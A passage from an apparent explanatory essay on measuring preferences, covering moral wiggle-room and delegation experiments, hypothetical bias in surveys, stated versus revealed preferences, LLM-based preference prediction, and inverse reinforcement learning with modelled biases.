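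In this second version, 44% of participants didn't click, and 86% of those chose A, accepting an even chance that the stranger would get only $1. Of the participants who clicked and found that interests conflicted, just 25% chose A. At these rates, the share who would choose B when interests conflict is

$$0.56 \times 0.75 + 0.44 \times 0.14 \approx 0.48$$

or 48%, compared with 74% when everyone knew.

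Preferences about who gets how much can't explain the drop. A woman who would pay a dollar to raise a stranger's income from $1 to $5 should want to know whether she can. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves. Spiekermann mentions a more charitable possibility, that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. These people are following their own rule, but it lets them keep the dollar even when one click would tell them whether giving it up would help.

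The basic finding has held up well. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. They found that 40% avoided easily available information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when experimenters provided it. That drop is large, though smaller than the original rates imply.

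The share of people who stay ignorant varies a lot, however. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) report that it ranged from 16% to 73% in 14 published studies of the game, with a median of 44%. Fewer people avoid the information when it is cheaper to get or when being fair costs them less. The default also matters. In an experiment Grossman published in 2014, far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to say whether they wanted to know, and fewer still when they would see the payments unless they declined.

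Some of what looks like willful ignorance must therefore be inattention, or the usual tendency to leave a form as it is. But Grossman and Hua also report that participants readily overcame a default of ignorance when ignorance no longer excused a selfish choice. Inattentive people would have had no reason to start paying attention then. Some studies, including ones of Norwegian participants and of donations, have found no effect, and nobody has a good explanation. A few people avoid information for the opposite reason, so that they won't be tempted to act selfishly.

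### Only pressure, or only an excuse?

If a woman shares when she knows the payments but avoids learning them when she can, her choices are conflicting evidence about what she wants. She may want the $6 and share only because she would otherwise look or feel bad. Or she may want the stranger to have the $5, and not knowing the payments lets her put that concern aside for a moment, as Hausman's friend Mary put aside her health at the dinner party.

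Giving her the facts and letting her choose again, which worked well for health plans, won't settle this. Once she knows the payments, she is responsible for them, so she may share for either reason. The analyst needs a situation in which she knows the outcomes but isn't responsible for them. For example, a computer could pick either $6 for her and $1 for the stranger or $5 for each, and she could say which she hopes for. A second test should give her the facts and let her choose in a way nobody can trace.

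| Why she shares when she knows the payments | If nobody can trace her choice | If a computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| She fears what others will think | Takes the $6 | Hopes for the $6 |
| She would feel guilty | Shares | Hopes for the $6 |
| She wants the stranger to have the money | Shares | Hopes for $5 each |

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the original results in a double-blind experiment, where the experimenters couldn't link participants to their choices. So fear of other people's opinion, the first row, can't be the whole explanation. The computer's picks in Bernheim and colleagues' experiment favour the second row over the third, at least for some participants. But 53% of the people in Comerford and Lades's study wanted the stranger to have more even when chance decided. That cost them nothing, so it doesn't show that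 they would give up a dollar. Most likely all three kinds of people exist, and an analyst who wants to know about the ones who didn't click will have to ask them the computer question.

Even a sincere answer may be affected by earlier excuses. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow (2000) in which two people each stuffed ten envelopes, but one was arbitrarily given more credit per envelope. The better-paid person then divided their joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Next, the same people divided money between two strangers in the same position, and still gave more to the better-paid stranger even though they had nothing to gain. People who had only divided money between strangers split it equally. So it's best to ask people what they think is fair before they have anything to justify.

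### Letting someone else decide

Handing over the decision is another way to avoid responsibility, and other people seem to accept it as an excuse. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and the second player and 1 each to the other two. He could also let the second player decide. One of the other two could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

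A first player who chose the unequal split himself lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If he delegated and the second player chose the unequal split, the first player lost 1.31 points on average and the second player lost 3.96. The delegation rate was 56% when punishment was possible and 17% when it wasn't. When punishment was possible, delegating was also the most profitable choice for the first player, earning 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the equal split and 4.73 for choosing the unequal one.

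Most of these players cared about the split and may have delegated just to keep their points, so an analyst who read delegating as indifference would badly misjudge them. The 17% who delegated without any threat, only six people, look more like people who dislike deciding, since they gave up control without avoiding any punishment.

Delegation can reveal more about people's preferences when they choose their delegate. In an experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010), agents advertised how much of a dictator's money they would pass on to the recipient, and the dictator picked an agent. Recipients got less than when dictators divided the money themselves, and dictators felt less responsible. Because the agents advertised their amounts, an analyst can see from a dictator's choice what he wanted his agent to do.

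People also delegate when they have no money at stake. Steffel and colleagues found in 2016 that people are more likely to delegate choices they make for others than choices they make for themselves, especially if the consequences could be bad. They delegated because the person who took over the choice could also take the blame, and that person's expertise made little difference.

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports that people delegated a moral decision more often to an AI system than to another person, although the previous finding might suggest they would avoid a machine because it is hard to blame. In two experiments, 5,639 participants decided between a real $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. Some groups could instead leave the decision to another participant, and others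 could leave it to an AI system. In the first experiment, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, which used broader samples of Germans and Americans, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person.

Hüholt and Szech think people use the AI to avoid responsibility. Participants delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), but delegated to a person less often (15.9% compared with 20.7%). Those who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 compared with 2.63 on a five-point scale). Hüholt and Szech suggest that participants convinced themselves to trust the AI so that they could hand it the decision.

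The reasons participants gave are harder to fit with this. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% expected a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility, although these percentages come from only about 27 people. Believing that the AI decides better could be the excuse, or it could be an honest mistake. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked, and it had learned from the choices of other participants. Telling them this would be a useful test, because people who sincerely expected a better decision should then lose interest in delegating to the AI.

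### Leaving it to chance

Leaving a choice to chance shifts some of the blame, but less than delegating it to another person does. In a version of Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment where the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, he lost 2.98 points if the die picked the unequal split and 4.64 if he picked it himself. But people also use chance when nobody is there to blame them.

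Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, studied applicants to German universities. A central clearinghouse asked each applicant for several rankings of universities, any of which might determine where the applicant got a place. Dwenger and colleagues excluded cases where applicants had a strategic reason to submit different rankings, and still found that 14% of applicants contradicted themselves. They estimate that at least a fifth of these, or about 3% of all applicants, got a place they liked less than one they would have got with consistent rankings.

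The proposed explanation is *responsibility aversion*. Someone who chooses a university will blame herself if she later finds that another would have been better. If she lets a coin toss decide, she can blame chance instead. Suppose one university is worth 10 to an applicant and another 9.8, and she expects a 40% chance of regretting her choice, which would take away 1. Choosing the better one is worth 10 − 0.4 = 9.6, while tossing a coin is worth 9.9, the average of the two universities. If the second university were worth only 8, the coin toss would be worth 9, and she would choose for herself. So when she tosses a coin, the analyst can infer that the two options are fairly close in value to her.

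Dwenger and colleagues also ran classroom experiments with shopping vouchers, where the rules were too simple to misunderstand. When students chose between two vouchers twice, knowing that only one of the choices would count, 28% picked a different one each time. When they could explicitly choose to leave the choice to chance, 53% did. The experiments don't settle what happened in the university applications, because the clearinghouse was complicated and applicants may have misunderstood how it worked.

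Some applicants may also have had no settled ranking. Sen (1997) points out that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. An analyst could distinguish this from responsibility aversion by asking which university the applicant would prefer to be assigned if they had no say in the matter. Someone who only fears regret should be able to answer, but someone with no ranking will still be unable to.

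People can also use a coin toss as an excuse. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez (2013) in which one person could propose to split $10 equally, keep $8, or toss a coin to choose between those two divisions. The toss would give proposers $6.50 on average, and 81% of them considered it fair, compared with 51% of recipients.

### When responsibility should count

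The pleasure or discomfort of choosing is real, so an analyst shouldn't always remove it. If a charity wants to know whether people will be glad they gave, the pride people take in giving is part of the answer. If a government will impose the outcome, nobody will feel proud of having chosen it, and Comerford and Lades argue that only choiceless utility, the utility of the outcome apart from responsibility for choosing it, should count.

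Suppose people would give €20 to protect a wetland. The wetland itself is worth €12 to them, and the other €8 is for the satisfaction of giving. If a government valued the wetland at €20 and taxed everyone that amount, each person would be €8 worse off. If the tax were €10, they would gain €2. A referendum falls between a donation and an imposed tax, because voters may feel partly responsible for the result. Comerford and Lades leave open how responsible they feel.

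Analysts should treat publicity the same way. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2019) puts a monetary value on public recognition in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. People who did well gained a lot from recognition, while people who did badly lost. An analyst should count these gains and losses if the policy will publish what people do, but leave them out if the publicity existed only in the experiment.

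A more serious objection is that guilt may express a moral view. Norma would enjoy receiving all the money, but she might also say, on reflection, that her guilt is right and that a government should divide the money equally. Choiceless utility measures what an imposed outcome is worth to her. It doesn't tell us what she thinks is just, and an analyst whose standard is what people endorse on reflection would have to ask her that separately. (Her friend's interests count in any case, so ignoring Norma's guilt is not a reason to give her everything.)

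### Comparing the rankings

To find out how much responsibility affects a choice, an analyst can keep the outcomes the same and vary who decides and who sees:

1. *Describe both outcomes completely*, including what everyone else gets, so that nobody can hide behind missing information.
2. *Let a computer decide.* Ask which outcome people would rather receive, and make it clear that their answers can't affect the result. Check that they believe this, since many of Comerford and Lades's participants apparently didn't.
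3. *Let people decide in private*, so that neither the recipient nor the experimenter can trace the choice.
4. *Let people decide in public.* Even a small change in what others learn can matter. When Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had newspaper readers share either €1,000 or €3,000, 7.6% of those with the larger sum gave exactly €500 if the recipient wouldn't learn how much there had been. Only 2.6% did so if the recipient would find out.
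5. *Offer a way out*, such as an unopened envelope, a delegate or a coin, and see who takes it.

Studies can use a different group for each step, which stops people from adjusting later answers to match earlier ones, or use the same people throughout, which shows which of them changed their minds. *Wigglers and the Willing* uses the same people, comparing how each person divides money with someone else, how they divide it between two other people, and how they divide it when they could plausibly deny responsibility.

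With Dana and colleagues' payments, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Who decides | Who sees | Share who rank $5 each first |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The stranger learns what she chose | 74% |
| The participant | Nobody can trace the choice | 60% |
| A computer | The stranger learns that a computer decided | 40% |

Being seen accounts for 14 percentage points here, and being the one who decides accounts for another 20. These are net figures, because some people may have changed their ranking in the other direction. An analyst advising on a public appeal for donations should use the 74%, and one designing a private donation form should use the 60%. For payments that a government will impose, the relevant figure is 40%, which means that most people would rather have the $6.

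## Asking people directly

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, lawyers had to work out what the damage was worth. Nobody buys a clean coastline, so economists had no purchases from which to estimate its value. They asked people what they would pay to prevent another spill.

An analyst can ask people about things their choices don't cover, such as a policy that no government has tried, or something nobody gets to choose, like the weather. She can also ask them to rank outcomes they had no part in choosing, so that pride or guilt about the choice doesn't affect what they say. But people don't have to act on their answers. Someone who says she would give €50 for the coast may care about it that much, may want to sound as if she does, or may not have thought about what else she could do with the money.

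### How much people overstate what they would pay

Hypothetical bias is the systematic gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has real consequences. To measure it, researchers ask some people what they would pay for a product and give others the chance to buy it with their own money. One common method gives buyers a reason to be honest about the highest price they would pay. Each buyer names that price and then draws another at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the one she named, she buys the product at the drawn price. Otherwise, she doesn't buy it.

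Suppose a mug is worth €8 to a buyer. She does best by saying €8. If she says €10 and draws a price of €9, she has to pay €9 for something worth €8 to her. If she says €6 and draws €7, she misses a bargain.

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies with about 45,000 observations and found that people overstated what they would pay by an average of 21%. The gap was larger for expensive products. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies on a wider range of subjects, including the environment and medicine. It found that people said they would spend about twice as much as they did, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). The true gap may be even larger, because the "real" purchases took place in experiments, where people may spend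 more freely than they do in shops.

The type of good probably explains much of the difference. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at things people buy for themselves, and most people have some idea what they would pay for a mug. Few have ever had to put a price on a public good such as environmental protection. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, reports that earlier meta-analyses put the overstatement for public goods at anywhere from 35% to 200%.

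Researchers disagree about how to ask. Marketing textbooks advise against asking people directly what they would pay, and recommend having them choose among several products with different features and prices. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that this indirect method overstated what people would really pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. However, Penn and Hu list choice experiments, which work in much the same way, among the methods that reduce the bias.

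Penn and Hu also estimated how well three remedies work:

| Remedy | What the researcher does | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Warns people that respondents usually overstate what they would pay, and asks them not to | 41% |
| Consequentiality | Stresses that honest answers matter, for instance because they may affect a decision | 95% |
| Certainty follow-up | Asks people how sure they are, and usually counts only the confident ones as buyers | 99% |

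If people say they would pay €20 but actually pay €10, cheap talk would lower the stated price to about €16, and a certainty follow-up would lower it almost to €10.

The evidence for cheap talk is weaker than the 41% suggests. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve papers that tested it. Only three clearly found that it worked, and another four had mixed results. Some of the successes show only that people who read the warning stated lower prices than people who didn't. Without real purchases for comparison, those results can't show whether the lower prices were more accurate. One study of apples did include real purchases, but the warning significantly affected how people valued only one of the features tested, and some of the bias remained. Researchers also use very different warnings. In the 172 papers that Xhakollari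 and colleagues reviewed, only about 10% of the scripts had all three parts of the original, which described the bias, explained it and said why it mattered.

A different weakness of certainty follow-up is that the estimate depends on the cut-off. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say they would pay €20 for something, but only 30 really would. If 32 of the 60 rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, counting only those people gives nearly the right total. But if only 15 rate it at 10, a cut-off of 10 gives half the true number. The analyst needs data on some real purchases to know which cut-off to use. Even when the total is right, the people counted may not be the ones who would pay, since a hesitant person may end up buying.

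Surveys about health care show who gets misjudged. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten studies that compared predictions from surveys with what people later did. The surveys correctly predicted 89% of the people who took up a test or treatment, but only 52% of those who didn't. If those rates held for a vaccine that 200 out of 1,000 people take, a survey would predict

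$$0.89 \times 200 + 0.48 \times 800 = 562$$

takers, almost three times the real number. The second rate is uncertain, though, and could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 72%.

Overstatement may not affect a ranking if people exaggerate everything equally, but it can if they exaggerate most about whatever makes them look good. Uneven exaggeration also distorts the difference between two prices. Suppose people really pay €4 for plain coffee and €5 for coffee with a sustainability label. If they say €6 and €7, both prices are wrong, but the difference still gives the label's true value of €1. If they say €4 and €7, the price of plain coffee is right, but the label looks three times as valuable as it is. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments and found that the bias in an average price is often a poor guide to the bias in a difference like this one, and that the two can have opposite signs.

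### Would you choose what makes you happier?

People can also say they would choose one option but that another would make them happier. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones (2012) showed this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* They gave about 2,700 people hypothetical decisions and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier.

One decision was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about 6. Other decisions involved trade-offs such as family against money.

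Across all the decisions, the two answers matched 83% of the time. Carelessness would explain some mismatches, but it should produce them in both directions about equally often. With the two jobs, more people chose the money while expecting to be happier with the sleep than the other way round.

Benjamin and colleagues' own explanation is that people want other things besides happiness. Respondents also predicted how each option would affect their family's happiness, their social status, their control over their life and their sense of purpose. These predictions helped explain their choices, even among people who expected the same amount of happiness. On this view, someone who takes the $140,000 to pay for her children's education isn't making a mistake, and an analyst who gave her the job that makes her happiest would be overruling her preference.

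Comerford and Lades suggest that responsibility could be part of the explanation. A mother might feel irresponsible if she turned down $60,000 a year, yet be content if her employer assigned her the job with more sleep. People may also be making a mistake, because they feel that a serious decision ought to be about money. An employer assigning the jobs should give her the better-paid one if she wants the money for her children, but the one with more sleep if she only dreads having turned the money down. Asking which job she would rather be *given* would help to distinguish these explanations.

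Both questions were hypothetical, so perhaps neither answer was what people would really have done or felt. In 2014 the same researchers published a study of 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts, which help determine where they work. The trade-offs implied by these rankings also differed substantially from those implied by how happy the students expected to be. Answers about life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than answers about happiness did, so the wording matters even when an analyst has decided to ask about well-being.

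### Choices against written instructions

People increasingly have to explain what they want to software that will act for them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* compared two ways of doing so. The experiment had 267 American participants:

1. Participants chose between two lotteries 13 times.
2. They wrote instructions telling an AI system how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing.
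3. They made 13 new choices between similar lotteries.
4. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from the first 13, and another predicted them from the written instructions.

Participants had good reason to write clear instructions, because an AI system's choices might determine their bonus. A copy of the system given their choices was right 74% of the time, and a copy given their instructions was right 71% of the time. A copy given no information about the participant was still right 65% of the time, because most people make the same choice in many of these problems.

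The difference of three percentage points is small, less than half a question out of 13, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. More surprisingly, the model needed only two choices to match the written instructions, if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to detect departures from expected utility. Two easy choices were not enough, presumably because nearly everyone answers easy problems the same way.

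The instructions seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from each participant's 13 choices, another copy of Claude that read only those instructions was right 73% of the time, so words can carry nearly as much information as the choices. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while people wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it. But in a repeat with GPT-5.4, the model's instructions did no better than the participants' own.

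The better method also varied from person to person, which an average doesn't show. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Participants were bad at telling which method worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two copies to act for them, and one was better, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably more than chance.

The copies were scored on how well they predicted participants' later choices, mistakes included, so these results don't show that the first copy better captured what participants truly wanted. Suppose a man writes "always take the higher average payout", then takes the lower one because the other lottery has confusing numbers. A model that follows his instructions gets a lower score for that question, although he might prefer its choice to his own. To find out whether the instructions or the choices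 better reflected what participants wanted, researchers would need to show them where the two disagreed and ask which they stood by, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with axioms.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Social media companies have far more than 13 choices to learn from. Twitter (now X) ranked posts by how likely it predicted each user was to like, reply to or otherwise engage with them. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) tested the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

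In February 2023, about 800 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected roughly the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. It also collected about ten that they would have seen if Twitter had shown the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. Users then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

| | Twitter's ranking | Latest tweets first |
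|---|---|---|
| Political tweets that expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Political tweets hostile to the other side | 46% | 38% |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter had selected, but they did not prefer the political ones it selected. Those tweets also left them feeling worse about their opponents. So ranking by engagement seems to have served users reasonably well on most subjects but badly on politics, where people may reply to a tweet because it infuriates them.

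Milli and colleagues also worked out what users would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. Users would have seen less anger and hostility, but they might also have seen more of what they already agreed with. Someone who says she doesn't want tweets that attack her own party is telling the truth about her wishes, but a feed that follows them will protect her from criticism as well as abuse.

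People's stated wishes may also make them look better than their actual preferences would. It is easy to tell a researcher that you would like a calmer feed, and nobody in the audit had to use one. Researchers could test this more fairly by letting users set their own feeds and checking whether they kept the calmer setting after a month. Keeping it would also be a choice, but a more considered one than typing an angry reply.

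### Using biased answers to correct choices

An analyst who has both survey answers and observed choices can use them together. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use the answers to sort people into types, and then learn from the choices each type makes. Answers that are badly wrong can still be good enough to sort people correctly.

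Their example is about retirement. An analyst wants to know how much poor health raises the chance that someone stops working. Comparing ill people with healthy ones could mislead her, because people who are less keen on work may also be more likely to fall ill. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are equal numbers of two types:

| | Keen on work | Less keen |
|---|---|---|
| Say they would be out of work if healthy | 10% | 50% |
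| Say they would be out of work if ill | 50% | 90% |
| Are out of work when healthy | 10% | 40% |
| Are out of work when ill | 20% | 50% |
| Fall ill | 20% | 60% |

Illness raises the chance of being out of work by 10 percentage points for both types, but people say it would raise the chance by 40. The records also overstate the effect, because most ill people are of the less keen type. In the records, 42.5% of ill people are out of work compared with 20% of healthy people, a gap of 22.5 points.

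The method goes as follows:

1. Before people decide, ask each of them how likely they would be to stop working if healthy and if ill.
2. Group people who gave the same answers.
3. Within each group, look at what healthy people and ill people actually did.
4. Average the results, giving each group its share of the whole population.

In symbols, let D be 1 for someone who is out of work, X a person's state of health and P the pair of answers. The share who would be out of work if everyone had health *x* is

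$$\mu(x) = \sum_{p} \Pr(P = p)\; E[D \mid X = x,\ P = p]$$

This would give 35% if everyone were ill (half of 20% plus half of 50%) and 25% if everyone were healthy. The 10-point difference is correct, even though everyone's answers overstated it.

The method assumes that the same hidden traits drive both the answers and the decisions, and that the answers are detailed enough to reveal those traits. Among people who gave the same answers, those who fall ill must be no more inclined to stop working, illness aside, than those who stay healthy. Suppose two women give the same answers, but one has a husband who will soon need constant care. The strain may make her ill, and caring for him may keep her from working. If she wasn't thinking of him when she answered, the analyst will wrongly attribute her decision to stop working to her illness. Each group of people with the same answers must also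 include both ill and healthy people so that the analyst can compare them.

Often the answers come from one set of people and the decisions from another. The analyst then can't group individuals in this way and gets a range instead of a single figure. Méango and colleagues show how to calculate the narrowest range that the two datasets allow.

They applied the method to an American survey that asked people under 65 in 2016 how likely they were to be working in two years, depending on their health, and recorded in 2018 whether they were. The answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 points. The effect estimated from actual decisions was smaller, and correcting that estimate with the survey answers hardly changed it. If the assumption holds, the gap arose more because people overstated the effect in their answers than because those who fell ill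 differed from those who didn't.

This corrects for who ends up in which circumstances. It shows what people would do if they were ill, but a man who retires out of discouragement and regrets it still counts as having retired.

### Asking a language model instead

People have written a great deal about what makes a life good, and language models are trained on much of it. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested how much GPT-5.4 had learned from this writing. They wrote 28 short life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They showed 2,907 Americans and the model pairs of these stories and asked which life they would prefer. They questioned the model before publishing any of the human results, so it couldn't have memorised them.

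Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. The model's choices correlated with people's at 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first, which corresponds to agreeing about two-thirds of the time. The model therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

It could do this without knowing anything about the individual. Suppose 75% of people prefer the first story in a pair. Two people picked at random will agree with probability

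$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

while a model that always picks the more popular story will agree with 75% of people. Abdel Haq and colleagues allow for this, and estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. It also put similar values on particular features. Its estimates of how much income people would trade for a longer life or for less hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones, which is impressive for someone's first guess but too rough for setting a pension.

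The human answers were hypothetical, so a model that matches them can have the same hypothetical bias. If people overstate how much income they would give up for a long life, a model that matches their answers perfectly will be wrong by the same amount. A model that predicts what most Americans prefer may also be no help to someone in the minority. Such a model could still be useful for testing a questionnaire before paying thousands of people to answer it.

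### Wording the question

Suppose a hospital is considering longer shifts with an extra day off each week. It can ask its nurses about this in several ways, and their answers may depend on how it asks.

The hospital should ask nurses how satisfied they would be with the new shifts if it plans to move everyone to them, or whether they would sign up if the shifts will be voluntary. A nurse might refuse to volunteer for shifts that keep her from putting her children to bed, but be glad of the extra day off if the hospital made the decision.

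The hospital must also decide whether to ask about the shifts or about what nurses hope to get from them. A nurse who says she wants longer shifts may be expecting more sleep, and she may be wrong about that. To avoid relying on her forecast, the hospital can ask what she wants from her working week, then use its own records to work out which shifts would provide it. Almost everyone wants more sleep, so it is better to ask how much pay or free time she would give up for another hour of it a night. If she already works long shifts somewhere else, she probably knows more about them than the hospital does, so it can ask whether she likes them.

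Reflection can change an answer too. The hospital could ask nurses once, give them the proposed timetable and an account of another hospital's experience, and ask again a week later. It needs to ask the first time before explaining anything, because nurses can't give an uninformed answer once they have read the timetable. If a nurse changes her mind because she had misread the hours, the second answer should count. If she changes it after an enthusiastic talk from the manager, the hospital should show her both answers and let her say which one she stands by.

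## Modelling biases when a machine infers goals from behaviour

A machine that learns from what people do usually can't stop to ask them what they meant. The basic version of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan perfectly apart from random slips. A bias model replaces that planner with one that makes particular mistakes, and the machine then works out the wants and the mistakes together:

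$$P(R, m \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid R, m)\,P(R, m)$$

Here R is the reward function and *m* describes the mistakes, such as a false belief or a degree of impatience. The first factor on the right is how likely the actions would be for someone with those wants and mistakes. The second is how plausible the combination was beforehand. The analyst can't infer this second factor from behaviour, so it has to come from normative assumptions.

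### A walk past the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built an early system of this kind. Their simulated walkers cross a small map to find somewhere to eat. One walker, Alice, sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead, even though another branch of the same chain was closer to where she started.

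Their explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, a form of present bias in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. In its simplest form, a reward *d* minutes away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice and the café 19. The nearer doughnut shop is three minutes away, the one on her route four, and the café five (all these numbers are invented):

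| Where Alice is | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on her route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/5 = 2.0 | 19/6 ≈ 3.2 |
| At the door of the second shop | – | 10 | 19/2 = 9.5 |

She prefers the café when she is at home but the doughnut once she reaches the shop door. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* because she doesn't foresee the change. Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*, meaning she knows she would give in at the door. If a six-minute detour avoids the shop, the café is still worth 19/7, or about 2.7, to her. That is more than the 2.5 for the nearer doughnut, so she takes the detour.

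An analyst who allows only for random error has to treat both walks as mistakes, and will also get Alice's tastes wrong if she passes the shop often enough. Evans and colleagues tested this with three walks by one person, two ending in doughnuts and one following Beth's detour to the café. A system that did not allow for present bias inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and had gone to the café by random error. The system that allowed for present bias gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café.

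Fifty people saw the same three walks, and 54% of them chose the café. This is limited support, because with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%, which includes an even split. The 54% is also a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with a 59% confidence in the café. If all 50 people had been 59% sure of the café, all 50 would have chosen it.

Their other experiments are more convincing. After seeing the walker go to the café twice, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people saw one of the walks without any background and explained it in their own words. In Beth's case, a noodle shop further along the route was closed. Many people guessed that the walker had wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The system can reach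 the same conclusion because it allows for the possibility that she believed the shop was open. A system that assumes she knew it was closed can't learn anything from her walk about whether she likes noodles.

In both cases, the system's three highest-scoring explanations were also the three that people gave most often. Temptation ranked below false beliefs and ordinary tastes because it explains Alice's behaviour only if her tastes fall within a narrow range. With the invented numbers, she would set out for the café and then stop for a doughnut only if the café were worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much to her as the doughnut. A false belief works for a much wider range of tastes, since she may just have wanted a doughnut and not known about the nearer branch.

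These experiments compare the system with people's judgements about imaginary walkers, so they show that it reasons somewhat as people do, but not that it finds out what anyone wants. The system also assumes that the walker's true preference is her ranking before any discounting. Hausman would object that his friend Mary, who ate the mousse, might not accept that ranking as hers.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

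Temptation explains Alice's choice only if her preferences fall within a narrow range, which makes it a less likely explanation but a more informative one. If Alice were perfectly patient, she would walk to the café whether it was worth slightly more than a doughnut or ten times as much. If she gives in, an analyst who knows how she discounts future rewards can infer that the café is worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much to her as the doughnut.

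In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same thing in simulations. In one, a driver has to merge between two other cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in the same way however much she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to overtake the car in front if she cares a lot about speed, but merges normally if she cares less. An observer had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, so a blind guess would give each a probability of 25%. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the observer still gave the true reward function a probability of about 25% on average (a logarithmic average). After watching a driver who planned only three steps ahead, the observer gave it about 50%.

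In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested, all but a version of loss aversion, could make behaviour more informative about goals than perfect rationality did. That result holds for the most favourable strength of each bias. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

Mistakes about the bias can do a lot of harm. Suppose an observer starts out undecided about whether Alice prefers the café or doughnuts, by a gap of 1 either way, and uses the Boltzmann rule with *b* = 1. Under this rule, she is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, times as likely to choose a doughnut if she prefers doughnuts than if she prefers the café. After she has eaten doughnuts on ten evenings, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, while an observer who had never watched her would still be undecided. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly treating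 a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than not observing them at all.

However, an approximate model of the bias was often good enough. The observer usually did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than when it used the Boltzmann rule. Even when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, it did better than if it had assumed noise. Chan and colleagues simulated all of these people, so they knew what each one wanted.

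Hard choices can be informative even when the person making them is unbiased. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that an observer can more easily identify how someone trades off two kinds of mistake when the decisions are more uncertain. If a doctor treats patients who are certainly ill and sends home those who are certainly well, her choices reveal nothing about how she weighs needless treatment against a missed disease. If she starts treating at a 20% chance of disease, she must think a missed disease is four times as bad as needless treatment.

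### Measuring the bias

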